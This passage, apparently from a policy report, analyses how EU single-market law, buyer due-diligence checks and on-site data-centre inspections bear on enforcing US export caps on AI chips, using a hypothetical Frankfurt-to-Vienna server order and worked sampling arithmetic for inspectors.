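The Court ruled that Luxembourg could require its own licence even though the goods had a transit document from another member. The treaty allowed members to restrict trade for public security, both external and internal. But a restriction is lawful only if no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. The Court said that confiscation might be disproportionate if sending the machine back to France would be enough. It left that decision to the Luxembourg courts, which had to consider how dangerous the goods were, how the breach happened and whether the trader had acted in good faith.

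In *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995), the European Court of Justice considered Germany's refusal to license the export of a vacuum furnace to Libya. Werner, a German company, had built a repair shop with a foundry there and wanted to supply it with the furnace. Germany had begun requiring licences for such exports to Libya in 1991 because it feared that the furnaces would help the country's missile programme.

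The Court first held that restrictions on exporting dual-use goods were part of the common trade policy, for which the Community, the EU's forerunner, had exclusive responsibility, even if a government called its restriction foreign policy. It then found that Germany had the necessary permission, because the Community's general export rules let members restrict exports on public-security grounds. A serious disturbance to a country's foreign relations could affect its security, so the German licence requirement was lawful. The current general export rules still contain that exception, and the Dual-Use Regulation expressly preserves it.

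On the same day, the European Court of Justice decided *Krimināllieta pret Pēteru Leiferu un citiem* (1995, cited here by its Latvian title). German prosecutors had accused Peter Leifer and two other men of sending equipment and chemicals to Iraq without licences between 1984 and 1988. The Court held that, where there was a threat to public security, a government could require a licence applicant to prove that the goods were for civilian use. Depending on the circumstances, including the political situation in the destination country, it could also refuse a licence simply because the goods were objectively suitable for military use. Any criminal penalties had to be proportionate to the security aim.

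These rulings give governments broad discretion. A member does not have to prove that a particular furnace will make a particular missile, and it may act to protect its foreign relations as well as its territory. Germany could plausibly argue that uncontrolled chip sales to China would harm its relations with the United States, and Werner gives that argument some support.

But the goods in the three cases were on their way to the Soviet Union, Libya and Iraq. To block a sale of servers that would stay in Vienna, Germany would have to explain why they threatened its security in Austria when the same servers in Munich did not. If it argued that someone might send them on to China, it would have to show that a milder measure, such as an end-use statement from the buyer, would not work. I expect a general ban on sales to Austria would fail that test, though the Court has never decided such a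 case.

### Turkey and Northern Ireland

Other arrangements are possible. Turkey and Northern Ireland each share part of the EU's trading system, but each has a control boundary that chips shipped within the EU do not cross.

Turkey's customs union with the EU removes tariffs on industrial goods but not export licences, because Turkey is outside the EU's customs territory. A Frankfurt firm sending servers to Istanbul needs a licence if Annex I lists them, and this is easy to enforce because there are still border posts.

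However, the control covers only the first leg. Once the goods reach Turkey, what happens to them depends largely on Turkish law and Turkey's willingness to cooperate. Turkey did not join the EU's sanctions on Russia, and in 2022 European and American officials pressed it over sensitive goods passing through to Russia. In March 2023 it began to block the transit of sanctioned goods. Turkey's customs posts gave it the means to do this, but persuading it to use them took months of diplomacy.

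When the United Kingdom left the EU, both sides wanted to avoid customs posts on the land border between Northern Ireland and Ireland, which has hundreds of crossings. Under the Northern Ireland Protocol, revised in 2023 as the Windsor Framework, many EU rules on goods therefore still apply in Northern Ireland, although it is legally part of the UK's customs territory. The checks take place within the UK, on goods crossing the Irish Sea, where ferries and ports already limit the number of routes.

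According to *New dual-use regulation EU 2021/821* (2021), a British government notice to exporters, the EU dual-use regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland, and licence applications from there to Britain's export control unit must comply with it. A British official may therefore apply EU law to a company in Belfast and British law to one in Birmingham.

Goods going from Great Britain to Northern Ireland are treated differently depending on the risk that they will enter the EU. Approved traders can use simplified paperwork for goods that will stay in Northern Ireland, while goods that may move on to Ireland go through fuller customs procedures. This system distinguishes partly by company and needs far fewer inspections than checking every lorry. But the UK and the EU agreed to it in a treaty under which both accepted duties. An American limit on Austria would have no such agreement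 behind it unless Washington negotiated one.

Northern Ireland also shows how an outside control could fail at more than one border. If Washington allowed chip exports to Ireland but capped those to the United Kingdom, a lorry could carry chips from Dublin to Belfast without a customs check. They could then go by ferry to Liverpool with few formalities, because the EU and the UK agreed to keep EU export restrictions on that route to a minimum.

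### The Dutch controls on chipmaking machines

The Netherlands is the best test of whether one member can run its own control inside the single market. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Its extreme ultraviolet machines were already on the international control lists, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. In 2023, after talks with the United States and Japan, the Netherlands used the public-security power in Article 9 to add a national licence requirement for some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines.

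The United States wanted broader controls, and in October 2023 it claimed jurisdiction over two further ASML models because they contained American parts. The Netherlands brought both under its own licensing in September 2024, so ASML then had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington. In 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls.

A buyer could in principle get around a Dutch rule by routing a machine through Belgium or Germany, since it can go there without an export licence. This is unlikely in practice because the machines are enormous and cost tens of millions of euros or more. ASML also knows every customer, installs the equipment and keeps it running, so nobody could quietly resell a machine through a distributor. The Netherlands may also require a transfer licence if the sender knows that the machine is going on to China. The Dutch experience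 is therefore weak evidence on whether a national control would work for AI chips, which fit in a suitcase and can change hands several times.

Several EU members adopted their own national control lists covering quantum computers and other new technologies, and the Commission worried that exporters would face 27 different systems. In a January 2024 white paper, it proposed more common controls and earlier discussion of national plans. In 2025 it recommended that members consult one another before adopting new lists, though they still decide for themselves.

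The Commission had more success with the common list. Article 17 allows it to update Annex I to match members' commitments in international export control bodies. The most important of these bodies for electronics is the Wassenaar Arrangement. It works by consensus and includes Russia, so new controls often stalled there after 2022. In September 2025 the Commission added several of the blocked items to Annex I, reasoning that EU members had already committed to controlling them. The additions took effect that November and included quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits.

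The dispute with Washington resumed in 2026 over the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the Dutch government considered such control over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026), drawing on Politico, reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has a direct interest because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

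Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026) reported that after the meeting, trade commissioner Šefčovič said "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He offered Washington closer coordination on an equal footing, but defended the EU's existing controls as effective, with "no leakage".

Šefčovič may well be right about ASML's largest machines, for the reasons above, but his claim is hard to believe as a general statement about European export controls. The EU now requires exporters of certain sensitive goods to include a contract clause against re-export to Russia, which would be unnecessary if nothing leaked. He was also talking about goods that leave the EU. Under EU rules, chips that go from Frankfurt to Vienna have not leaked, so his claim would not reassure an American official trying to enforce a cap on Austria.

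### The Frankfurt order under EU law

Whether the EU list covers the distributor's 2,000 chips depends on their technical details. If they are Nvidia H100s in servers of eight, they probably fall under 4A003, an old entry in Annex I. It applies to computers with an "adjusted peak performance" above 70 weighted teraflops. This measure counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers. The server version of the H100 can do about 34 trillion of these per second, or 34 teraflops, so eight chips reach 272. The formula multiplies this by 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the type of processor. Even with the 0.3 multiplier, the result is about 82, above the threshold of 70.

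AI training mostly uses numbers shorter than 64 bits, though, so a chip with little 64-bit hardware could be excellent for AI and still score low on this measure. The seller would then have to check whether the 2025 advanced computing entries apply. The European list covers some AI chips, but an exporter cannot assume it matches the American one.

For the trip to Vienna, the answer makes almost no difference. A listed server needs the note on its invoice, but only an item on Annex IV would automatically need a transfer licence, and AI servers are not on it. Changing the destination changes what officials can do:

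| What happens to the servers | EU rule that applies | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| They go to Vienna and stay there | Invoice note only (Article 11(9)) | Nobody can stop the sale |
| They go to Vienna, and the distributor knows they will continue to China | Possible transfer licence (Article 11(2)) | Germany, if its law provides for one |
| The Viennese buyer later exports them to China | Export licence if listed (Article 3); otherwise possibly Articles 4, 9 or 10 | Austrian licensing officials, and customs wherever the servers leave the EU |
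| They go from Frankfurt to Zurich | Export licence if listed, but a standing EU authorisation covers most such goods | German customs |
| They go from Frankfurt to Istanbul | Export licence if listed | German licensing officials and customs |

In the first case, the one that would break the hypothetical American cap, neither government has a usable power. According to German Customs' *Dual-use items*, German customs officers can demand a licence when goods leave the EU, but the Viennese order stays inside it. Austrian customs officers have an even weaker basis for acting, because Austria licenses goods that leave the country, and these goods are entering it.

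The American rule does not fill the gap. It binds the distributor, but a German customs officer can hold a shipment only under EU or German law. A German court would also need a basis in EU or German law to order the distributor to stop. BIS could ask the German government for help, but EU law limits Germany's power to restrict trade with another member state.

EU law does not generally forbid the distributor to comply with US export controls, either. The EU's Blocking Statute, which bars European companies from complying with certain foreign laws, covers only American sanctions against Cuba and Iran, according to Chambers. Germany also has an anti-boycott law, but a numerical limit on chip exports to Austria seems unlikely to count as a boycott.

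Competition law is a bigger problem. To protect itself, a chip designer might bar its Frankfurt distributor by contract from selling to Austria. Since the 1960s, EU competition law has treated contracts that seal off one member state's market from another as a serious restriction of competition. A court might accept the argument that American law left the company no choice, but relying on it would be risky. A clause requiring the distributor to obtain any necessary BIS licence before a sale would be safer, because it does not single out a member state.

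The EU could help enforce an American control more easily by recording where the chips are than by restricting sales between members. A duty to report transfers of large numbers of AI chips would resemble the rule on encryption products and leave free movement intact. Putting AI chips on Annex IV would instead require a licence for every transfer between members, whether from Frankfurt to Paris or from Frankfurt to Vienna. The Commission probably cannot do this through its power to update the lists by itself, so the members and the European Parliament would have to agree. Many of them think the problem is that the American rules treat European countries differently.

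## Checking buyers before chips enter the zone

No official can stop servers on the road from Frankfurt to Vienna, so the easiest time to refuse a sale is before the seller ships them to Frankfurt. American law leaves most of that decision to sellers, who carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. BIS normally reviews a buyer only when someone applies for a licence, and a sale to a German-owned firm in Germany rarely needs one.

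### What a seller has to know

Liability under many EAR provisions depends on "knowledge". The definition, quoted by the American law firm MassPoint, includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them. A server maker that suspects its Frankfurt distributor of supplying a capped Austrian buyer therefore can't protect itself by not asking.

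In *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the EAR, BIS advises sellers to start by looking for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a wrong user, use or destination. Its examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who offers cash for something that buyers usually finance, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

If there are no red flags, the seller may rely on what the buyer says and has no general duty to check it. If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about the end user, the end use and the final country, then reassess all the information. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. A seller that ships anyway risks being found to have known of a violation.

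BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning where the goods will go. A policy of avoiding unwelcome information usually counts against the company in an enforcement case. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, so the firm may be liable if a sales clerk hears the real destination in casual conversation.

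Under this system, sellers have to ask questions only when they see a red flag, so a buyer with a well-prepared story can avoid them. Some of the flags also work badly between neighbouring countries. One is equipment that doesn't suit its destination, such as BIS's example of a 120-volt machine ordered for a 220-volt country, but Germany and Austria use the same voltage and plugs. Another is a buyer who becomes evasive about whether the goods are for domestic use, export or re-export. A German firm could honestly answer "domestic" and still deliver to Vienna, since EU law doesn't treat that delivery as an export. Sellers would do better to ask for the installation address.

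If a server maker had no reason to suspect a resale, only the distributor is liable for it. But the maker can become liable later, because the EAR forbid anyone to service an item knowing that a violation has occurred. BIS treats a service request as a red flag when the item needed a licence and it is unclear whether anyone obtained one. If a data centre in Vienna asked for repairs to servers that the maker had sold to a buyer in Frankfurt, the maker would have to resolve any doubt about the licence before sending a technician.

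### The 2025 guidance on AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven further red flags specific to AI chips. One is a customer that received no such chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or whose purchases rose sharply afterwards. Others include a residential address on a large order, a company with almost no online presence, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space.

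BIS recommends that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It also suggests getting written confirmation from the data centre that the user is allowed to operate there and that the building can run the servers. A visit by the supplier or an independent auditor is better.

A site's power supply is a useful check because it is hard to fake. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the distributor's 250 servers need about 2.5 megawatts before cooling. A site with one megawatt to spare cannot be their real destination. BIS advises extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, but this order alone would fall below that level.

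For resellers, BIS suggests asking whether the buyer will use the chips, hold them as stock, resell them to a named customer or rent out their computing power. A buyer holding stock should estimate how likely it is to re-export the chips rather than sell them at home. It should also promise to follow the EAR and to "flow down" the same obligation to its own customers. Inside a customs union, these promises can continue to cover the chips after the customs paperwork stops. But nobody has to send the promises to BIS, and dishonest buyers will sign them too.

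BIS offered these steps as advice and urged them especially for customers outside a group of countries that includes every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. That focus makes sense if the concern is chips reaching China, but a seller trying to keep to a cap on Austria would need to check buyers in Frankfurt just as carefully.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires, rather than advises, chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers to comply with its new control on remote access. The checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control from China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster notes that liability still depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. A seller therefore has to ask a data centre who will rent its machines as well as who owns it.

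BIS has not settled what sellers must do when an organisation on its Entity List owns part of the buyer. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive some or all American goods. In September 2025 BIS extended those restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more. A seller that knew of a listed shareholder would have had to work out the size of its stake or, failing that, seek a licence. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a listed shareholder is a reason for caution, but sellers do not have to calculate its stake.

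### Tracing owners and auditing sellers

Avellar and Grunewald, in a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, rate three ways of strengthening these checks. "Medium" means a sophisticated buyer could still get round the check, and "low" means a moderately resourced buyer could do so alone. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and they did not test any of the methods.

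| Check | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced checks on ownership and restricted-party lists | Medium | Databases may miss owners behind complex company structures |
| Independent audits of sellers' checks | Medium | Sellers decide which customers to report |
| Comparing stated use with line of business | Low | A front company can choose a business that fits |

Sellers now mostly collect a buyer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and accounts. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald would also have them collect the real owners and their shares, the directors, the addresses of the sites and the intended use. Software would then search company filings for links to restricted firms. The search is only as reliable as its data, which became harder to get in Europe in 2022, when the EU's highest court struck down the public's general right to search registers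 of companies' real owners.

Audits would test whether sellers had done this work and had not deliberately avoided information about their buyers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit auditors, which it does not yet do, and require a report on any customer that buys more than a set number of chips in 12 months. An online platform would compare the reports with export licences and shipment filings to catch sellers that leave customers out.

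That comparison works for an American company shipping to a distributor in Frankfurt, but not for the distributor's next sale, to Vienna, which leaves no export record. To check that sale, an auditor would need the distributor's sales ledger and an independent record to compare it with, such as the VAT reports that tax offices hold.

Comparing a buyer's intended use of the chips with its business can expose a biology laboratory that wants far more computing power than its work requires. But almost any company can now explain a large order by saying that it plans to train or run AI models. Avellar and Grunewald recommend the check mainly for places with a low risk of diversion, or alongside other checks. It may work somewhat better in the EU than their low rating suggests, because limited companies there generally have to file accounts. For example, 250 servers at a plausible €250,000 each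 would cost more than €60 million, and a small Viennese firm's accounts might show that it could not pay for them.

### Europe's Russia rules as a precedent

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU faced a similar problem with goods reaching Russia through countries such as Turkey. It responded by requiring exporters to do more before the first sale.

Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to include a contract clause banning re-export to Russia when they sell to buyers outside the EU, except those in close partner countries such as the United States and Japan. The contract must provide an adequate remedy for a breach, such as termination or a financial penalty, and exporters must report any breach they learn of to their national authority.

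Since December 2024, exporters of high-priority goods have also had to assess and document the risk that their products will reach Russia, and adopt procedures to reduce that risk in proportion to their size. The EU drew up the list of these goods with the United States, Britain and Japan. The list has about 50 customs codes for items that Russia needs for its weapons, and its top tier consists of integrated circuits. Ukraine has recovered many of the listed items from the battlefield.

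Banks can use the list too. BIS recommends that they compare their customers with firms that have shipped these goods to Russia since 2023, using commercial data or the free lists of the Trade Integrity Project, a British initiative. Banks have their own reason to check, because BIS may treat a bank that finances a sale despite red flags as having knowledge of the violation, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Banks could be especially useful inside a customs union, where a payment from Vienna to Frankfurt leaves a record but moving the servers creates no customs record.

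These rules are better suited to enforcing an American control at the EU's outer border than between member states. A Frankfurt distributor could copy the Russia clause to forbid re-export to China, but a clause forbidding sales to Austria would raise the competition law problem. The EU's risk-management duty also exempts firms that sell high-priority goods only within the EU or to close partners, so it would not cover the Vienna delivery.

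There is little evidence that the measures work. B4Ukraine, a coalition that campaigns for stronger sanctions, gives the fullest critique of the European approach in *EU Technology-Trade Sanctions on Russia*. It argues that European exporters can avoid liability because EU law requires more knowledge to establish it, and much less checking by exporters, than American law does.

In one anonymised case, an EU manufacturer learned in 2019 that investigators had repeatedly found its satellite antennae and positioning modules in Russian military drones. It kept supplying the same Russian distributor for two more years. B4Ukraine's legal reviewers thought exporters in many such cases could have avoided triggering any duty to report or seek a licence. Under the American definition of knowledge, "conscious disregard" would be an obvious charge.

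Prosecutors have struggled too. B4Ukraine reports that by mid-2024, Stuttgart prosecutors had closed 44 of their 52 Russia and Belarus sanctions cases without action, explaining that many of the accused had misunderstood the embargo and so lacked intent. A documented risk assessment could help in such cases, because a company that has recorded a risk can hardly claim later that it was unaware of it.

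But the antenna case ended before the new duties existed, and prosecutors opened most of the Stuttgart cases before the risk duty applied. These cases are evidence that exporters needed clearer duties, but we can't use them to judge whether the new ones work. The American record is also less impressive than B4Ukraine's comparison suggests. The coalition itself notes that the four largest American chip companies more than doubled their combined exports to Armenia and Georgia between 2021 and 2022, although BIS had publicly identified both as diversion hubs. Some of that growth may have been legitimate, but rules that were stricter on paper did not stop it.

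B4Ukraine wants the EU to make the American red-flag list legally binding. The Commission tried to strengthen the rules on exporters' knowledge and checks between 2016 and 2021, but member states that were worried about their technology exporters resisted.

### A file on 2,000 chips

Suppose an American server maker receives the Frankfurt distributor's order for 250 servers. Following BIS's advice, it would open a file with the distributor's business licence, ownership, delivery and installation addresses, planned activity and signed promises. What it finds should decide the response:

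| What the file shows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The distributor's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen | Refuse, unless BIS grants a licence |
| The servers are for a named data centre in Vienna, and nobody has a licence | Refuse, because the maker's own sale would count as an export to Austria |
| The distributor will not name its parent company | Ask again, and refuse if it still won't answer |
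| The distributor registered in 2024 and has never bought AI chips | Ask about its finances, its customers and its managers' previous companies |
| The delivery address is a freight forwarder near Frankfurt airport | Ask where the servers go next |
| The servers are for stock, with no customer yet | Ask which countries it expects to supply, and obtain a written promise to seek any licence needed |
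| The user is a German-owned hosting company whose Frankfurt site has confirmed space and power for the servers | Approve |

The distributor is buying for stock. BIS treats uncertainty about the final user as a red flag, especially for advanced computing items, but the maker could reasonably approve the order in instalments and ask where the first servers went before releasing the next batch.

When the Viennese data centre orders the servers some weeks later, the distributor has to open its own file. If the delivery address is in Vienna and the cap is full, it should refuse the order. If the buyer gives the address of a rented hall in Frankfurt, the order looks like the last row of the table. The distributor should ask the hall's operator directly whether the buyer has a contract there for 2.5 megawatts, since the buyer could forge a contract.

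Checking the order is harder if the distributor is buying for customers in five member states. Suppose it wants 100 servers for Germany, 60 for France, 40 for the Netherlands, 30 for Poland and 20 for Austria, and the rule leaves the first three countries unrestricted and caps Poland. The maker can ship 200 servers without a licence and hold back the other 50. BIS might license the Polish servers if Poland's cap has room, but not the Austrian ones.

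The checks now involve company registers in five countries and four languages. The distributor may not want to reveal its customers to a supplier that could approach them directly, so an independent auditor might have to hold the names. Because the servers are interchangeable, the distributor could send 20 of the "German" servers to Vienna and its totals would still look right unless someone had matched serial numbers to installation addresses. The maker could keep a list of serial numbers and addresses and compare it with later repair requests.

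### Small resellers and forged papers

Heavier screening burdens small resellers most. A firm that sells two servers a year needs the same list searches and ownership checks as one that sells 250, but has far fewer sales to pay for them. Avellar and Grunewald accept that screening takes a lot of resources, so they would reserve enhanced checks for high-risk cases and audits for customers above a threshold. However, a threshold gives buyers a reason to split their orders.

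Sellers also need help understanding the rules. *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for CSIS (Powers 2026), reports that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. Large distributors can hire lawyers to interpret the rules. Small resellers may stop selling AI chips, which would leave fewer firms to supervise but also less choice for the universities and small companies that buy from them.

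Red flags also apply to many honest buyers. An honest AI start-up founded in 2024 would raise two of them, because it was incorporated after October 2022 and bought no advanced chips before then. Suppose one new buyer in 100 is a front company, and the flags apply to every front company and half of the honest buyers. The seller would then have to investigate about 50 honest firms for each front company it found.

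Forgery is the more basic weakness, because most KYC checks compare one document with another. A broker can forge an end-use certificate or pay someone to act as a director, and many company registers record whatever the founders file. Avellar and Grunewald answer that each check makes smuggling more expensive and difficult, and that these effects add up when sellers combine several checks. That is probably true of small brokers, but a state-linked buyer can afford to set up a company with real accounts and a real data centre.

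The checks also depend on the seller wanting to know the truth. B4Ukraine describes a maker of measuring systems whose EU subsidiary made a large shipment to a Turkish broker in March 2023. Days later, the broker sent a similar shipment, listed as the same manufacturer's products, to the manufacturer's subsidiary in Russia. If the manufacturer arranged this, a clause against re-export would have been useless, because the only company able to enforce it would have wanted the goods to reach Russia.

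Even an honest seller's records on a buyer are out of date soon after the sale. A Frankfurt hosting company that passes every check in March can move its servers to Vienna in June, and the seller may never find out.

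## Inspecting data centres after delivery

If a Frankfurt hosting company quietly moves its servers to Vienna, its purchase papers still look valid, so someone has to go to the address to find out whether the chips are there. BIS calls this an end-use check. It makes a few before shipment, to see whether a buyer is genuine, but almost all are "post-shipment verifications", in which an official visits the buyer to check that the goods are there and being used as declared.

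### From a shipping record to a rating

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes how BIS carries out a check. Analysts search shipping records, licences and intelligence for risky shipments. They may pick exports that needed no licence, so they could pick the Frankfurt distributor's order. BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges a visit through the US embassy. After the visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings, and a BIS supervisor decides which one to give.

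A check is rated "favourable" if the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" if there are signs of a breach, such as goods in the wrong place, and "unverified" if the officer could not complete it, perhaps because the company refused access or could not be found. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, analysts should put the company on an internal watch list. An unfavourable rating should also start an investigation, while an unverified one can put the company on BIS's public Unverified List, which makes American suppliers wary of it. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* warns exporters that a failed check can limit their own ability to ship.

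Avellar and Grunewald describe how a thorough inspection of AI chips would work. The company first sends its end-use statement, any licence, receiving logs, a map of the racks and an inventory with serial numbers, and names the staff who will meet the inspectors. On site, the inspectors choose serial numbers at random, ask to see those chips, check that the equipment works and photograph it. Their report lists each discrepancy with the company's explanation.

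Some discrepancies have innocent causes. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year. The owner should have a repair record for each replacement, which an inspector can ask the manufacturer to confirm.

A serial number on a label is weak evidence of a chip's identity, because labels can be removed. A better test uses a secret key stored inside the chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector uses the manufacturer's records to identify the chip from its signature. This takes longer than reading a label and works only when the chip is powered on. The inspector should also disconnect the server from the network, since a fake chip could otherwise pass the number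 to a genuine chip in another country and return its signature.

### Permission to enter

International law bars one state's officials from exercising authority on another's territory without its consent, so an American officer visiting a data centre in Frankfurt has no warrant and cannot force entry. BIS's export control officers, stationed at embassies and consulates, do most of the inspections. BIS also sends special agents from the United States to countries that the officers do not cover. One regional post is at the US consulate in Frankfurt. In *Regional End Use Monitoring*, Gonzales presented the programme from that post to an audience in Norway, so an officer there may deal with several governments.

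BIS can put pressure on companies by restricting their access to American goods. In October 2022 it adopted a policy of starting to list companies if their government had blocked a check for 60 days. That delay may be tolerable for a machine tool bolted to a factory floor, but servers are much easier to move. A lorry can carry 30 of them the roughly 700 kilometres from Frankfurt to Vienna in a night, and a few days' notice is enough to empty a data hall.

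Once the servers have moved from Germany to Vienna, the officer needs a new arrangement with Austria, because German consent does not cover a visit there.

A company that has sold 40 servers could borrow 40 similar ones from a partner in Vienna, show them to the inspector and return them the next day. The inspector would detect this by checking serial numbers, but not by counting machines. If the company has sites in several member states, inspecting them at the same time would also help. BIS would need consent from all the governments beforehand, preferably through a standing agreement.

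The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its November 2026 rule that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. These countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system. If the United States capped chip exports to Austria but not to Germany, Germany would have more to lose from these measures because its access would be unrestricted.

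### Officers, checks and money

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the total. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, so each did roughly 135 checks in the year, or two or three a week. The checks covered everything BIS controls, of which AI chips are a small part.

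Peters (2026), the enforcement chief of BIS, told Congress in February that the enforcement arm had received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and that resources were "spread thin". In July the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), gave the 2026 figure as $122 million in *FY27 BIS Budget* and asked for $301 million for 2027. The money would raise enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. The legal news site Mondaq reports a request of $450 million for the whole agency, up from $235 million. At the 2025 rate per official, 65 officials would make nearly 8,800 checks a year.

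The Russia audit reports that of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, together nearly 20%. BIS cited this share as evidence that the checks work. In the State Department's similar programme for weapons, just under a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Neither share is an estimate of how many exports are diverted, because officials choose shipments that already look suspicious.

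The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covered China and Hong Kong, counted 642 post-shipment checks over five years against 9.3 million exports, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. BIS had reasonably objected to a similar comparison in an earlier audit on Russia, because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm goods, pose little risk.

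Auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in BIS's system and that 23 of those had never taken place. Managers learned this only from the audit. In the Russia audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks, and one company was added to the watch list 706 days after BIS closed its case. One analyst searched 12 months of shipments for targets, while another went back as far as five years. Hiring more officers would allow more visits, but BIS also needs people and software to act on the results.

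The auditors asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush. That may be a fair objection to a worldwide target, which depends on judgements about risk, but the right number of chips to check in a single data centre can be calculated.

### How many chips to check

Suppose the 2,000 chips should all be in one hall in Frankfurt, but 5% of them, or 100 chips, have gone. An inspector who picks one serial number at random has a 95% chance of finding that chip in place. The chance that every pick turns out fine shrinks with each further pick, so for a missing share *p* and *n* random picks:

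chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, an inspector who makes 59 random picks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, since the chance of finding none is 0.95^59, or about 0.049. If only 1% are missing, the same confidence takes 299 picks. The number of picks needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the missing share. These figures allow the inspector to pick the same chip twice; without repeats, 58 and 277 picks are enough for a site with exactly 2,000 chips.

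At five minutes per chip, 59 checks take about five hours, or a day's visit, and 299 take about 25 hours. The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips barely depends on the size of the site, which makes sampling efficient for very large data centres. However, 1% of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips. To have a 95% chance of detecting that just 20 were missing from a site that size, the inspector would have to check about 13,900.

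The sampled chips must also be spread across the hall. Thieves and smugglers usually take whole servers, so the eight chips in a server tend to disappear together. Reading all 64 chips in eight servers is therefore closer to eight checks than 64, with about a one-in-three chance of finding a missing server when 5% are missing. To make the 59 checks required, the inspector should pick one chip from each of 59 servers.

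The inspector needs an even larger sample if the company has replaced the missing chips with fakes. If the fakes fool the inspector half the time, 5% missing is effectively 2.5%, and the inspector needs to check 119 chips.

If an inspector checks 59 of a data centre's 2,000 chips and finds none missing, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the chips are missing. But if 20 chips were missing, the inspector would still have a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong.

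### The missing list

This arithmetic works only if the inspector picks from a list of the chips that should be there. An inspector who picks from the racks instead will never select a missing chip. If 1,900 of the 2,000 chips remain, the inspector could check all 1,900 and find nothing wrong.

BIS does not have a good list of the chips at each data centre. According to Avellar and Grunewald, its licence applications and export filings show how much a buyer has received in total rather than what is on site now. American record-keeping rules do not require ordinary buyers to keep inventory logs, but data centres that BIS has approved as validated end users must keep them and report to BIS twice a year.

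The problem is worse for the Frankfurt distributor, because it is supposed to sell its stock. If an inspector finds its warehouse empty, the servers may have gone lawfully to Munich or unlawfully to Vienna. The distributor's invoices should show which, but the distributor writes them itself. An inspector could check one invoice by visiting the Munich customer.

Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspection without a list can still catch gross violations, such as when a buyer of tens of thousands of chips has only one building, which can hold a few hundred.

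One proposed remedy is a central BIS registry of chip serial numbers and owners. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the related proposal that a single body should know each chip's intended location and track the chip through every resale. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

A registry would be especially useful in a customs union. Suppose a Frankfurt company sells 160 chips to a buyer in Vienna. If it reports the sale, BIS can see that the chips need a licence. If it doesn't, the registry still lists them in Frankfurt, and an inspector can ask to see them there. The company must then explain why they are missing, which would otherwise go unnoticed.

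The weak point is that the scheme needs re-exporters and governments everywhere to cooperate, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that they would. Congress is considering a version of it in the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers were negotiating in November as part of the annual defence bill. According to Rehman's (2026) blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the text that a House committee passed in March would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each advanced chip's location and user but would not require it to.

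### The dummy servers

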